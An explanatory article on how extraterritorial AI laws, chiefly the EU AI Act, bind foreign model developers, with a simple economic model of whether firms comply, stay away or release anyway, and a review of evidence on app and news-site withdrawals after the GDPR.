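# How extraterritorial AI rules change who builds and releases models

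## What extraterritorial AI rules require and whom they bind

Extraterritorial AI rules bind organisations based outside the country or bloc that made the rules, usually because people inside it use their products. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. It places much the same duties on any company that develops large AI models and offers them in the EU, whether the company is based in San Francisco, Hangzhou or Paris. South Korea has a law with a similar reach. California and New York also regulate the developers of the largest models, and few such developers can avoid both states.

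Legislators apply AI rules to foreign developers because people can use software made in other countries. If the Act bound only European firms, it would miss many of the models that Europeans use, and European developers would have to meet requirements that their competitors did not. But a developer abroad has choices that a European one mostly lacks. It can comply, or it can keep the model out of the EU. It can also publish the model's trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download, after which no regulator can recall the copies.

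Some critics of such rules expect the paperwork to favour the largest labs, which already employ lawyers and safety teams. Others expect it to push capable models toward open release, beyond the reach of the rules. The rules may also do neither, because complying costs little compared with training and the European market is too big to give up. Which of these happens depends a good deal on what the law requires, and of whom.

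### How a rule attaches to the place of use

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since 25 May 2018, set the pattern for extraterritorial AI rules. Article 3 covers any firm with an establishment in the EU, wherever the firm processes its data. It also covers firms with no presence in the EU if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people there or monitor their behaviour there. A foreign website that quotes prices in euros and ships to Portugal is probably covered, as is a free American game that tracks its German players for advertisers. A website is not covered merely because people in Lisbon can load it.

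Cooley's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, groups the AI Act with the GDPR as a law with extraterritorial effect, though the two apply under slightly different conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, an annotated copy of the provision from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, the Act binds any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, whether the provider is in the EU or a third country. The Act reaches further for finished AI systems, applying whenever someone uses a system's output in the EU. It exempts models built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market.

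Much then depends on a few definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office supervises the companies behind general-purpose models. A *provider* is an organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. *Placing on the market* means making a model available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even for free.

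A company that gives its model weights away is as much a provider as one that sells subscriptions, but a student who uploads a hobby model probably is not, since no commercial activity is involved. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules still apply to a model that a company uses only internally if those internal processes are essential to a product or service for third parties, or if they affect the rights of people in the Union.

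In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that clarify who counts as the provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises them. Uploading a model to a repository that another company hosts does not make the host the provider. If a developer releases a model only outside the EU and another firm later builds it into a product for the European market, the model counts as placed on the EU market at that moment, and the original developer is its provider. But if the developer has explicitly excluded the EU, for instance in its licence, the firm that brought the model in takes on the provider's duties.

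A downstream company, meaning one that builds on or modifies somebody else's model, can also become a provider by changing the model enough. Under the guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most companies that adapt a model do not become providers. Those that do must document only their own changes, unless the model is in the Act's top tier, in which case they must meet all of a provider's obligations.

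### Two tiers of duty

The Act and its guidelines classify models largely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The lower threshold is 10^23 FLOP. As a rule of thumb, a model above it is general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Future of Life Institute's typical example has about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model above the threshold that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather is not general-purpose because its abilities are too narrow. The 10^23 figure comes from the guidelines, not the Act, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

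The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it trained on, using the AI Office's template. Providers that release a model under a genuinely open licence are exempt from the first two duties only.

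A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside the Union, by written mandate, before it places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the law firm's copy of the provision. The AI Office can then deal with the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Open releases below the top tier are also exempt from this duty.

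The top tier begins at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Act presumes that a model above this level has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models and therefore carries "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through the many products built on it. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks throughout its life, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of being able to foresee that it will.

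Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and it can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. A provider may therefore contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results, although the duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission may also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, it can change the threshold without the full legislative procedure.

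The operations counted toward the top tier include those used to generate synthetic training data, even data the developer discarded. The count excludes operations used for failed experiments or to generate publicly available synthetic data. Providers may estimate the total if the estimate is accurate to within 30% and they record their assumptions.

The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. The Code is a voluntary EU document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that signs it can cite it as evidence of compliance, but signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance because the Code is not a formal European standard. A provider that does not sign has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and should expect more questions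 from the AI Office. Signing a chapter therefore makes the compliance process more predictable.

### Fines, inspections and recalls

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the power to enforce them took effect only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

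Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, withholds documents or supplies misleading ones, refuses access to a model, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested.

That cap is 3% of turnover for firms with more than 500 million euros in turnover and 15 million euros for smaller firms. A firm with 100 billion euros in turnover therefore faces a fine of at most 3 billion, while a start-up with 30 million could in theory lose half a year's revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and is unlikely to start with the maximum, but small firms still face larger potential fines relative to their revenue, which is likely to concern cautious investors.

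The European Commission's powers to evaluate models and request their withdrawal may be stronger tools than fines. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the model's programming interface or further means, including source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that the provider fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Companies that build on a model can prompt these steps by reporting a provider they suspect of a breach through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

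A provider can easily withdraw a hosted model by switching off access for European users, but recalling weights that thousands of people have already copied is much harder. The Commission's powers are also weaker outside the Union. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 allow AI Office staff to enter premises and seize copies of records when they investigate a product, such as a chatbot, that runs on its maker's own model. This power covers only premises in the Union. Against a developer with no office, customers or revenue in Europe, the Commission can mainly threaten to close a market that the developer may not be using.

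### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union made those amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The stated reason for easing the Act was that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

The relief went mostly to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers particular uses of AI rather than general-purpose models as such. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the new dates. Rules for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Generative systems on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December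 2026 to mark their output as machine-made. A new ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, applies from that date.

The amending regulation left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a note by the law firm Steptoe, says the changes neither suspend nor defer them. Europe's delay of the AI Act therefore applies to a recruiter's CV-sorting software, for example, but not to the general-purpose model it runs on.

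Small and mid-sized firms also got simpler paperwork for high-risk systems, and some fines for firms just above the small-business limit are now capped at the lower of the two amounts. For model providers fined under Article 101, the higher amount still applies, whatever the firm's size.

### Three other laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature amended to bring it closer to California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to collect fines for at least a year. All three laws use a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's.

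| Law | What triggers it | Size threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Placing a model on the EU market, from anywhere | About 10^23 FLOP for basic duties, 10^25 for systemic risk; no revenue test | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Training a frontier model; no clause on territory | 10^26 FLOP; the heavier duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
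| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in New York | 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Conduct, including conduct abroad, that affects the Korean market or users | 10^26 FLOP for safety duties; separate revenue and user tests for appointing a local representative | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |

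The American laws set size thresholds by both compute and revenue, so a young company that trains an enormous model on investors' money avoids the heavier duties until its revenue also passes the threshold. The EU has no revenue test, so a small lab whose model passes 10^25 FLOP has the same evaluation and incident-reporting duties as Google. The penalties differ even more. California's million-dollar fine is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company subject to it, and South Korea's fine of 30 million won is less than a month's pay for a senior researcher at a leading lab. If foreign rules are changing what developers do, the EU's are the most likely cause, and most of the evidence concerns them.

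### The Brussels effect, and how to tell whether a rule did anything

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' adoption of an EU rule worldwide when the law requires it only for Europe. She argues that this happens because the EU is a large, rich market, its rules are often the strictest, and running two versions of a product can cost more than applying the strict version everywhere. The effect does not occur when separate versions are cheap to run.

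Microsoft and Facebook responded to the GDPR in opposite ways. In April 2018, Reuters reported that Facebook was moving about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America off terms with its Irish subsidiary, which put them outside the law's protection. In May, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide.

Developers can vary some aspects of an AI model by country more easily than others. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, so a copyright policy that changes the training data changes the model for everyone. One set of safety evaluations also serves every country. Release dates and product features are easy to vary by country when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but nearly impossible to vary once the weights are public, even if the licence sets different terms for different countries. One might therefore expect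 a much stronger Brussels effect on how companies build and test models than on when and where they launch them.

Checking such expectations means estimating what would have happened without the law, and most of the studies of the GDPR do this with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that the law affected with the change over the same period in a group that it did not. Suppose developers launch 100 new apps a month in the EU and 100 elsewhere before a law, and 80 and 110 after it:

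The number of apps a month fell from 100 to 80 in the EU and rose from 100 to 110 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between these changes, −20 − (+10) = −30 apps a month.

A simple before-and-after comparison would show a loss of 20. The method gives 30 because it assumes that, without the law, EU launches would have grown by 10, as launches elsewhere did. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can check whether the two groups moved together before the law, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

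The method is less reliable for an extraterritorial rule because the rule usually affects the comparison group too. If 5 of the 10 extra apps elsewhere came from developers who had dropped Europe because of the law, ordinary growth was only 5, the true loss in the EU was 25, and the estimate of 30 is too high. This is an example of leakage, the movement of activity to places or actors that a rule does not cover. A Brussels effect makes the estimate too low. If developers applied the European rule everywhere and launches elsewhere would otherwise have grown by 20, the true loss in the EU was 40.

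## How a developer decides whether to comply, stay away or release anyway

A developer outside the EU with a new general-purpose model can meet the provider obligations and sell in Europe, keep the model out of Europe, or release it there and ignore the obligations. Economists usually treat a choice like this as a comparison of expected profits, as Gary Becker did for crime in 1968. A simple version needs four quantities:

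- V is the profit the developer expects from the EU, before any compliance cost or penalty.
- F is the fixed cost of complying, which stays the same however many customers the developer has.
- p is the chance that the European Commission penalises a developer that does not comply.
- K is the penalty the Commission could actually collect.

Complying yields V − F and staying away yields 0. Releasing without complying yields V − pK on average, because the developer keeps the profit and pays K with probability p. F and pK are therefore alternative prices for entering the European market, and the developer compares V with the lower one:

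- It complies if F is at most pK and less than V.
- It releases without complying if pK is less than both F and V.
- It stays away if V is less than both F and pK.

V affects only whether the developer enters. Once it has entered, complying is better than taking the risk if p is above F/K. If complying costs 5 million euros, it is the better choice once the chance of a penalty passes 0.8% for a developer that could lose 600 million, or 33% for one that could lose 15 million.

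### Three developers

All the figures in this example are invented except the Act's penalty caps. Complying costs every developer 5 million euros, and p is 10%. Developers that sell in Europe earn a quarter of their turnover there and keep a fifth of that as profit, so V is 5% of turnover. The amounts are in millions of euros.

| Developer | V | K | pK | Comply | Stay away | Release without complying |
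|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with turnover of 20 billion | 1,000 | 600 | 60 | 995 | 0 | 940 |
| Firm with turnover of 50 million | 2.5 | 15 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Open-weight developer with no sales or assets in the EU | 0 | about 0 | about 0 | −5 | 0 | about 0 |

The lab complies, because spending 5 million avoids an expected loss of 60 million. The 50 million firm would lose money by complying, since F is twice its European profit, but it gains 1 million on average by releasing without complying. The open-weight developer gains nothing by paying for compliance, and both releasing without it and staying away yield zero. It probably releases, because putting weights on the internet for everyone is easier than keeping Europeans out.

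The open-weight developer escapes the penalty because it has no business or assets in Europe, not because its weights are public. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models openly, but it has a lot to lose in Europe, where it sells goods and cloud services. The Commission can also enforce a penalty against a Paris start-up that gives its weights away.

Stricter enforcement affects the three developers differently. If p rises to 20%, the 50 million firm's expected penalty rises to 3 million, which exceeds its European profit, so it leaves the market. No value of p makes it comply, because V is less than F. It would comply only if compliance were cheaper or its European business were larger. The open-weight developer does not react, because its expected penalty is zero at any value of p.

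The same assumptions sort every firm that sells in Europe by turnover:

| Chance of a penalty | Stays away | Releases without complying | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below €30 million | €30 million to €1.67 billion | above €1.67 billion |
| 20% | below €60 million | €60 million to €833 million | above €833 million |
| 50% | below €100 million | none | above €100 million |

Moving from the top row to the bottom row makes many mid-sized firms comply, but it also drives firms with turnover of 30 to 100 million out of Europe.

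### The 15 million euro floor

Every model provider with less than 500 million euros in turnover faces the same maximum fine of 15 million euros. That is 30% of turnover for the firm with 50 million euros, compared with 3% for the lab.

This makes the fine more frightening for a small firm but not a better deterrent in the calculation above, because F is also a sum in euros and the expected fine, 10% of €15 million, is less than F. A real firm would see a one-in-ten chance of losing €15 million as worse than a certain loss of €1.5 million, since the fine could bankrupt it. But a firm with €4 million cannot pay more than that, so K may be much lower than the legal cap. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Cautious founders and investors will mostly think about the risk of bankruptcy, while reckless ones will mostly think about how little money a regulator could collect.

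The Act's relief for small firms does not cover fines on model providers. Under Article 99, which covers AI systems, small and medium-sized companies pay the lower of the two amounts for "each fine referred to in this Article", according to *Chapter XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Act's penalty provisions. Fines on model providers come under Article 101, which has no such clause, even after the European Union's July 2026 amendments.

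The difference matters most to a start-up that sells a chatbot built on its own model. Under the same European Union amendments, the AI Office supervises the chatbot and fines its maker under Article 99, which sets lower maximum fines for smaller companies. If the firm with 50 million euros in turnover counts as a small or medium-sized company, its maximum fine for a breach involving the chatbot would usually be 1.5 million euros. The maximum is still 15 million if the breach involves the underlying model.

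The European Commission must consider a provider's commitments under the Code of Practice when it sets a fine under Article 101. Signing the Code may therefore lower K for a small firm. Extending the Article 99 relief to model providers would lower K further, to 1.5 million for the 50 million firm. That would remove much of the fear of bankruptcy, but it would also give the firm less reason to comply unless F fell as well.

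### What p and K look like so far

The Commission's power to fine model providers dates only from August 2026, so nobody can estimate p from past cases. Its early steps suggest that p differs a lot between developers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia and asked about safety, security and training. A developer on that list can assume that the AI Office is watching. For each of the many small developers not on it, the chance of a penalty is probably far below 10%.

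The AI Office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as the tool of first choice, and fines or withdrawals may follow if dialogue is not sufficient. A developer that ignores the rules may therefore get a warning and a chance to comply before it risks a fine.

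Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), however, the European Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Even a 2% annual risk adds up to almost 10% over five years.

K depends on where the developer keeps its money. The Commission can ask member states to help it collect a fine, but American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. A similar case has already arisen under the GDPR. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no establishment in the EU, 30.5 million euros. The authority noted that earlier fines from other European authorities did not seem to have changed the company's conduct.

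### Delay and costs that grow with sales

Complying can also cost a developer time. Let d be the share of its European profit that it loses by launching later, and c the share it spends on compliance work that grows with sales, such as handling incident reports from users. Complying then yields (1 − c − d)V − F. This beats releasing without complying only if

F + (c + d)V < pK.

For the 20 billion lab, the left side is 5 million plus 1,000 million times (c + d), and the right side is 60 million. The lab complies only if c + d is below 5.5%, which equals 20 days of sales if a model earns its European profit evenly over a year before a newer one replaces it. A one-month delay would cost the lab 83 million euros, almost 17 times the fixed cost, and would push it toward releasing without complying.

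But a lab with a large European business can lose more than the fine. The Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the matter is urgent and there is a prima facie breach. If such an order would cost the lab half a year of European profit, or 500 million, the expected loss from ignoring the rules rises from 60 million to 110 million. Complying and releasing a month late would cost 88 million, so the lab complies. It can also reduce d by preparing the documents during training, or launch on time elsewhere and a month later in Europe.

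A month's delay costs a large developer more euros than a small one, but both lose the same share of their European profit. Delay and variable costs therefore give the largest labs no particular advantage, but fixed costs do.

### Why fixed costs favour scale

Five million euros is 0.025% of the 20 billion lab's turnover and 10% of the 50 million firm's. The lab can spread the cost over more customers, and often over more jurisdictions, since one set of safety evaluations may meet both Californian and EU requirements. The lab can even come out ahead if the rule drives smaller rivals out of Europe and their customers bring the lab more than 5 million in extra profit.

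Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, showed that privacy rules can have this effect even when the burden of complying falls on consumers. They modelled an established generalist, such as Google News, and a specialist that might enter the market, such as a celebrity gossip site. The generalist covers all of a reader's interests fairly well, and the specialist covers one of them better. Each firm earns more from a reader if it can use her data to target adverts. A privacy law then requires both firms to ask for her consent. Each firm's request takes a little of her time and annoys her slightly, however many of her interests the firm covers.

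Suppose, with invented numbers, that gossip makes up 20% of a reader's interests, and that the specialist's quality is 10 and the generalist's is 6. Adding the specialist is worth 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 to her. If consenting makes her worse off by 1, she avoids a specialist that asks for it. She still accepts the generalist, because without it she would lose 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 on the other 80% of her interests. The specialist can keep her only by not using her data.

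If targeted adverts bring in 10 for all of a reader's attention and untargeted ones bring in 4, the law cuts the specialist's revenue from 2 to 0.8. If entry costs 1.5, the specialist would enter the market only without the law. When it stays out, the generalist gets all of the reader's attention and earns 10 instead of 8.

A specialist with a wider niche or a bigger lead in quality would still enter, so the law mainly hurts entrants that are small and only slightly better. Campbell and colleagues found the effect strongest where firms cannot adjust their prices, such as free websites funded by advertising. A specialist that charges can cut its price to make up for the trouble of consenting, though this only partly solves the problem. When the model lets firms invest in quality, the generalist never invests more under the law than without it. Simple standard consent forms or letting people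 consent once for all firms would weaken the effect. Studies of market concentration after the GDPR have tested the theory. Marthews and Tucker (2019) likewise argued that protecting privacy and promoting competition can conflict.

The AI Act works differently, because the provider bears the cost and users have no consent requests to click through. The closest parallel is probably a bank or hospital vetting its AI suppliers. Vetting a supplier costs roughly the same whether its model only transcribes speech or also writes code and reads scans. A customer that wants to vet only one supplier therefore has a reason to choose the one with the broadest model, even if a specialist's model is better at one task. Much like standard consent forms, the Code of Practice and the AI Office's templates reduce the work for everyone and help small providers most.

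### What the calculation leaves out

In practice, few firms with a billion euros in turnover would ignore the law as the one in the invented example does, partly because customers care about compliance. A company that builds a regulated product on somebody else's model needs the provider's documentation, and a bank's legal department may refuse a supplier that has none. If half of the 50 million firm's European customers would not buy a model that breaks the rules, the firm's profit from releasing without complying falls from 2.5 million to 1.25 million. That is less than the expected penalty of 1.5 million, so the firm stays away. Customers can also raise p by complaining to the AI Office.

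Reputation matters too, especially to developers that want government contracts or a say in future rules. According to the Commission, most providers that must manage systemic risks had signed the Code of Practice and were carrying it out before August 2026, while the Commission could not yet fine them. Some were no doubt preparing for the fines. Others may have thought most of the work was worth doing anyway. If so, the true F, the extra cost the law imposes, was small. The Future of Life Institute adds that signatories may benefit from greater trust and that the AI Office has promised support to new developers of systemic-risk models.

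Compliance should also get cheaper with practice. A provider writes its first copyright policy from scratch and later edits it. If the 50 million firm paid 5 million in the first year and 1 million in each of the next two, complying would cost 7 million over three years, against 7.5 million in European profit. Complying would then be slightly better than staying away. A firm that cared only about expected profit would still release without complying, because its expected penalties over three years would be 4.5 million.

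The calculation is least realistic for developers that publish their weights, because many of them do not release models to make sales. Some want to recruit researchers or get outsiders to improve their software. Others want to weaken a rival that charges for a similar model, or to sell the chips and cloud services that models run on. These benefits come from around the world, so a developer can get them without any European customers. Losing access to the European market would cost such a developer little, and even a modest benefit from publishing would outweigh a penalty that nobody can collect.

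## App withdrawals and firm exits after the GDPR

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, app developers and publishers around the world faced much the same choice that foreign model developers now face under the AI Act, and many left the European market. More than a thousand news sites, most of them American, blocked European readers, often with a notice citing the law. About a third of the apps on Google's Play Store also disappeared that year, but the law's role in that is much less certain.

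### What disappeared from the Play Store

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on the Play Store, the main app store for Android phones, from July 2016 to October 2019. No public catalogue of apps exists, so the economists started from a partial list, added the "similar apps" that Google suggested for each one, and repeated this until only new releases turned up. They checked every app once a quarter and counted it as an exit when it stopped appearing.

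The number of apps rose from 2.1 million in mid-2016 to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by almost a million, or 32%, by the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps left in a typical quarter before the GDPR, and 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when it took effect.

New apps are harder to count because the economists found them through Google's suggestions, which showed only 44% of apps in the quarter of launch and 89% within four quarters. Their data end five quarters after the GDPR took effect, so launches in 2019 look scarcer than they were. To correct for this, they compared groups of apps at the same age, for instance all those found within three months of launch. By this measure, launches fell by 47.2%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 30% to 60%.

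The fall in launches matters more than the exits. The developer of an existing app knows how many people use it and will pay for compliance only if those users are worth the expense. The apps that left were therefore mostly little used, and together they accounted for about 3.3% of usage. The developer of a new app has to guess how many people will use it. If developers guess badly, a law that discourages launches will stop apps that would have become popular as well as apps that would have failed.

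### What the missing apps were worth

Comparing the fall in app launches with the fall in usage shows how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. If a law stops 47 of 100 planned apps and developers can predict success, the 47 are the weakest, and the other 53 attract almost as much use as all 100 would have. If nobody can predict it, the 47 are a random draw, and the other 53 attract only about 53% as much use.

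Janßen and colleagues measured usage as new user ratings, which closely track installations, divided by the number of Android users. The combined usage of each new group of apps fell by 45.3% after the law, almost as much as the number of launches. By this measure, the missing apps would have been about as useful as the ones that appeared. In earlier work with Luis Aguiar, co-author Joel Waldfogel reached a similar conclusion about recorded music.

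To estimate how much consumers lost, the economists used a structural model, which specifies how people choose between products and has parameters that are estimated from data. In each quarter of the model, people either take up a new app or take none. The parameter σ measures how easily one app replaces another. At σ = 0, an app competes with other apps no more closely than with the option of taking none. At σ = 1, apps are perfect substitutes, and extra ones add nothing. Consumer surplus is the most people would be willing to pay for something minus what they do pay. In this model it is roughly proportional to N^(1−σ), where N is the number of apps.

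The economists estimated σ at 0.36. If 47.2% of apps are lost at random, 52.8% remain, and raising 0.528 to the power 1 − σ, or 0.64, gives about 0.66, a loss of about a third. The full model gives a loss of 32%. This long-run figure applies once the smaller groups of new apps have replaced all the apps launched before the law.

Janßen and colleagues also varied their assumptions:

| Assumption | Loss of consumer surplus |
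|---|---|
| Main estimate | 32% |
| Law removes a third of apps instead of 47% | about 20% |
| Developers can partly predict success | 17.5% |
| Apps replace one another easily (σ = 0.75) | about 13% |

The 17.5% figure is probably more realistic than the headline one. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, while launches fell by 47%, so developers seem to have some idea of what will succeed. The match between launches and usage also depends on dividing usage by the number of Android users, which was growing. This adjustment is reasonable because a growing market helps every app, but without it, usage fell by 32% and the average new app attracted about 28% more use than before. Launches and usage would also fall together if people were losing interest in new apps, however well developers could predict success.

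The surplus figures leave out the benefit from better privacy. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that drop continued an earlier decline. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users lose about $29 each per year from having fewer apps and gain $1 to $11 from less intrusive ones, but they have little confidence in the dollar value of the loss.

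### Was it the GDPR or Google?

Janßen and colleagues could not find a comparison group unaffected by the law. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the app store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The economists concluded that the law had affected developers almost everywhere, but the figures would look the same if something else had caused apps to leave almost everywhere.

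In *Response*, the Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) argued that economists had mistaken a purge of Google's Play Store for an effect of the GDPR. They pointed out that a developer could keep an app in the store forever for a single $25 payment, so abandoned apps and clones had accumulated for ten years. In 2017 Google threatened to remove apps that handled sensitive data without a privacy policy, and that December it announced minimum technical standards. Kollnig and Binns argued that these measures led to the purge in 2018.

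The timing of the decline partly supports them. Daily counts show that 116,654 apps disappeared on 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. The total fell by another half a million by the end of April, held steady for a month, and then dropped by about 750,000 between 19 May and October. Around two-fifths of the decline therefore came before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues checked the store quarterly, so their data cannot distinguish losses in April from losses in June.

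The pattern of exits has also been cited as evidence that the law caused them. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter (29.7%, against 15.6% for the rest). Apps that left had received fewer updates, and apps that earned money from in-app purchases were less likely to leave. These patterns fit the GDPR, but they also fit a purge of neglected apps and apps without privacy policies.

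The apps also disappeared outside Europe. Janßen and colleagues checked the Play Store in the United States and several other countries and found that apps missing in Germany were missing there too. Google lets developers choose the countries where an app is available, and Europe produced less than 18% of the store's revenue. A developer who only wanted to avoid the GDPR could have withdrawn an app from Europe and kept it available elsewhere. Some developers of nearly worthless apps probably withdrew them everywhere anyway, but it is hard to believe that hundreds of thousands did.

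The evidence that Google purged apps also has gaps. Kollnig and Binns had no record of what Google removed in spring 2018 and inferred the purge largely from the fall in the number of apps. Google says it took down more than 700,000 apps in 2017, yet the total kept growing that year. According to the headline of an article they cite, the technical standards applied to new and updated apps, which would explain a drop in launches better than it would explain mass removals. They reposted their criticism in June 2022 as *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, with the added subtitle "Nearly Impossible to Study without Platform Data". Google may also have tightened its rules partly because of the GDPR, in which case both sides are partly right.

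Apple's App Store is the closest thing to a control group, since Google's policies do not apply there. Its number of apps held steady between the first and second quarters of 2018, then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million, in line with a decline that had begun in 2016. If the GDPR had driven out a third of Android apps, one would expect some effect on the App Store too.

Apple's launch figures, however, support the economists' account. Launches on its store fell from about 200,000 a quarter in mid-2017 to about half that in late 2018. Google's store saw a similar fall, so a purge by Google cannot be the whole explanation. The GDPR may not be the whole explanation either, because launches began to fall on both stores before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute the early fall to developers anticipating the law, since an app earns money over several years and a law due in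 2018 makes a launch in 2017 less attractive. But when they searched developer forums, they found almost no discussion of the GDPR before 2018, so the market was probably already slowing for other reasons.

Their survey of about 650 German developers in October 2019 also points to a smaller effect than the loss of a third of all apps and half of all launches. Because of the GDPR, 6.5% said they had deleted at least one app for good, 13.7% had removed one temporarily, and 8.6% had held back an app that was ready to launch. Developers who had given up entirely were less likely to answer, so the true shares may be higher.

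Janßen and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Kollnig and Binns. The closest thing to one is an interview with co-author Joel Waldfogel, the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022). He called the wave of exits unimportant because the apps had so few users, and accepted that Google's own cleanup had caused some earlier exits. He also said that both exits and lower entry had occurred at Apple, though the paper's Apple data cover only entry. Kesler, another co-author, still lists the study as a working paper. Its estimate of the long-run loss of usage differs between versions, at 31% in the working paper and 26% in a University of Cambridge seminar announcement, *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*.

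The criticism probably discredits the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of apps. The law very likely discouraged some launches, but it probably did not cause the whole 47% fall. If it caused half of the fall, the economists' model implies a loss of about 15% of consumer surplus when an app's success is completely unpredictable, and a smaller loss when success is partly predictable.

### News sites that blocked Europeans

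It is much easier to tell why news sites withdrew, because many of them gave a reason. In *A Bestiary of Blocking*, Afroz, Javed and colleagues (2018) tested 7,081 popular websites from London, Sofia and Frankfurt before and after the GDPR took effect. Between the tests, 74 sites became unavailable from all three cities. Of these, 40 showed a page that named the GDPR, and seven returned an error code meaning "unavailable for legal reasons". All 47 were local news sites. The other 27 gave vague errors and may have failed for unrelated reasons. Fewer than 1% of the tested sites had therefore visibly withdrawn because of the law.

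South (2018), in *More than 1,000 U.S. news sites are still unavailable in Europe*, found that about a third of the 100 largest U.S. newspapers were blocking European visitors in August 2018. An independent archivist, Joseph O'Connor, counted 1,071 U.S. news sites that were unavailable in the EU that month, according to TechRadar's *Over 1,000 US news sites still unavailable in EU following GDPR*.

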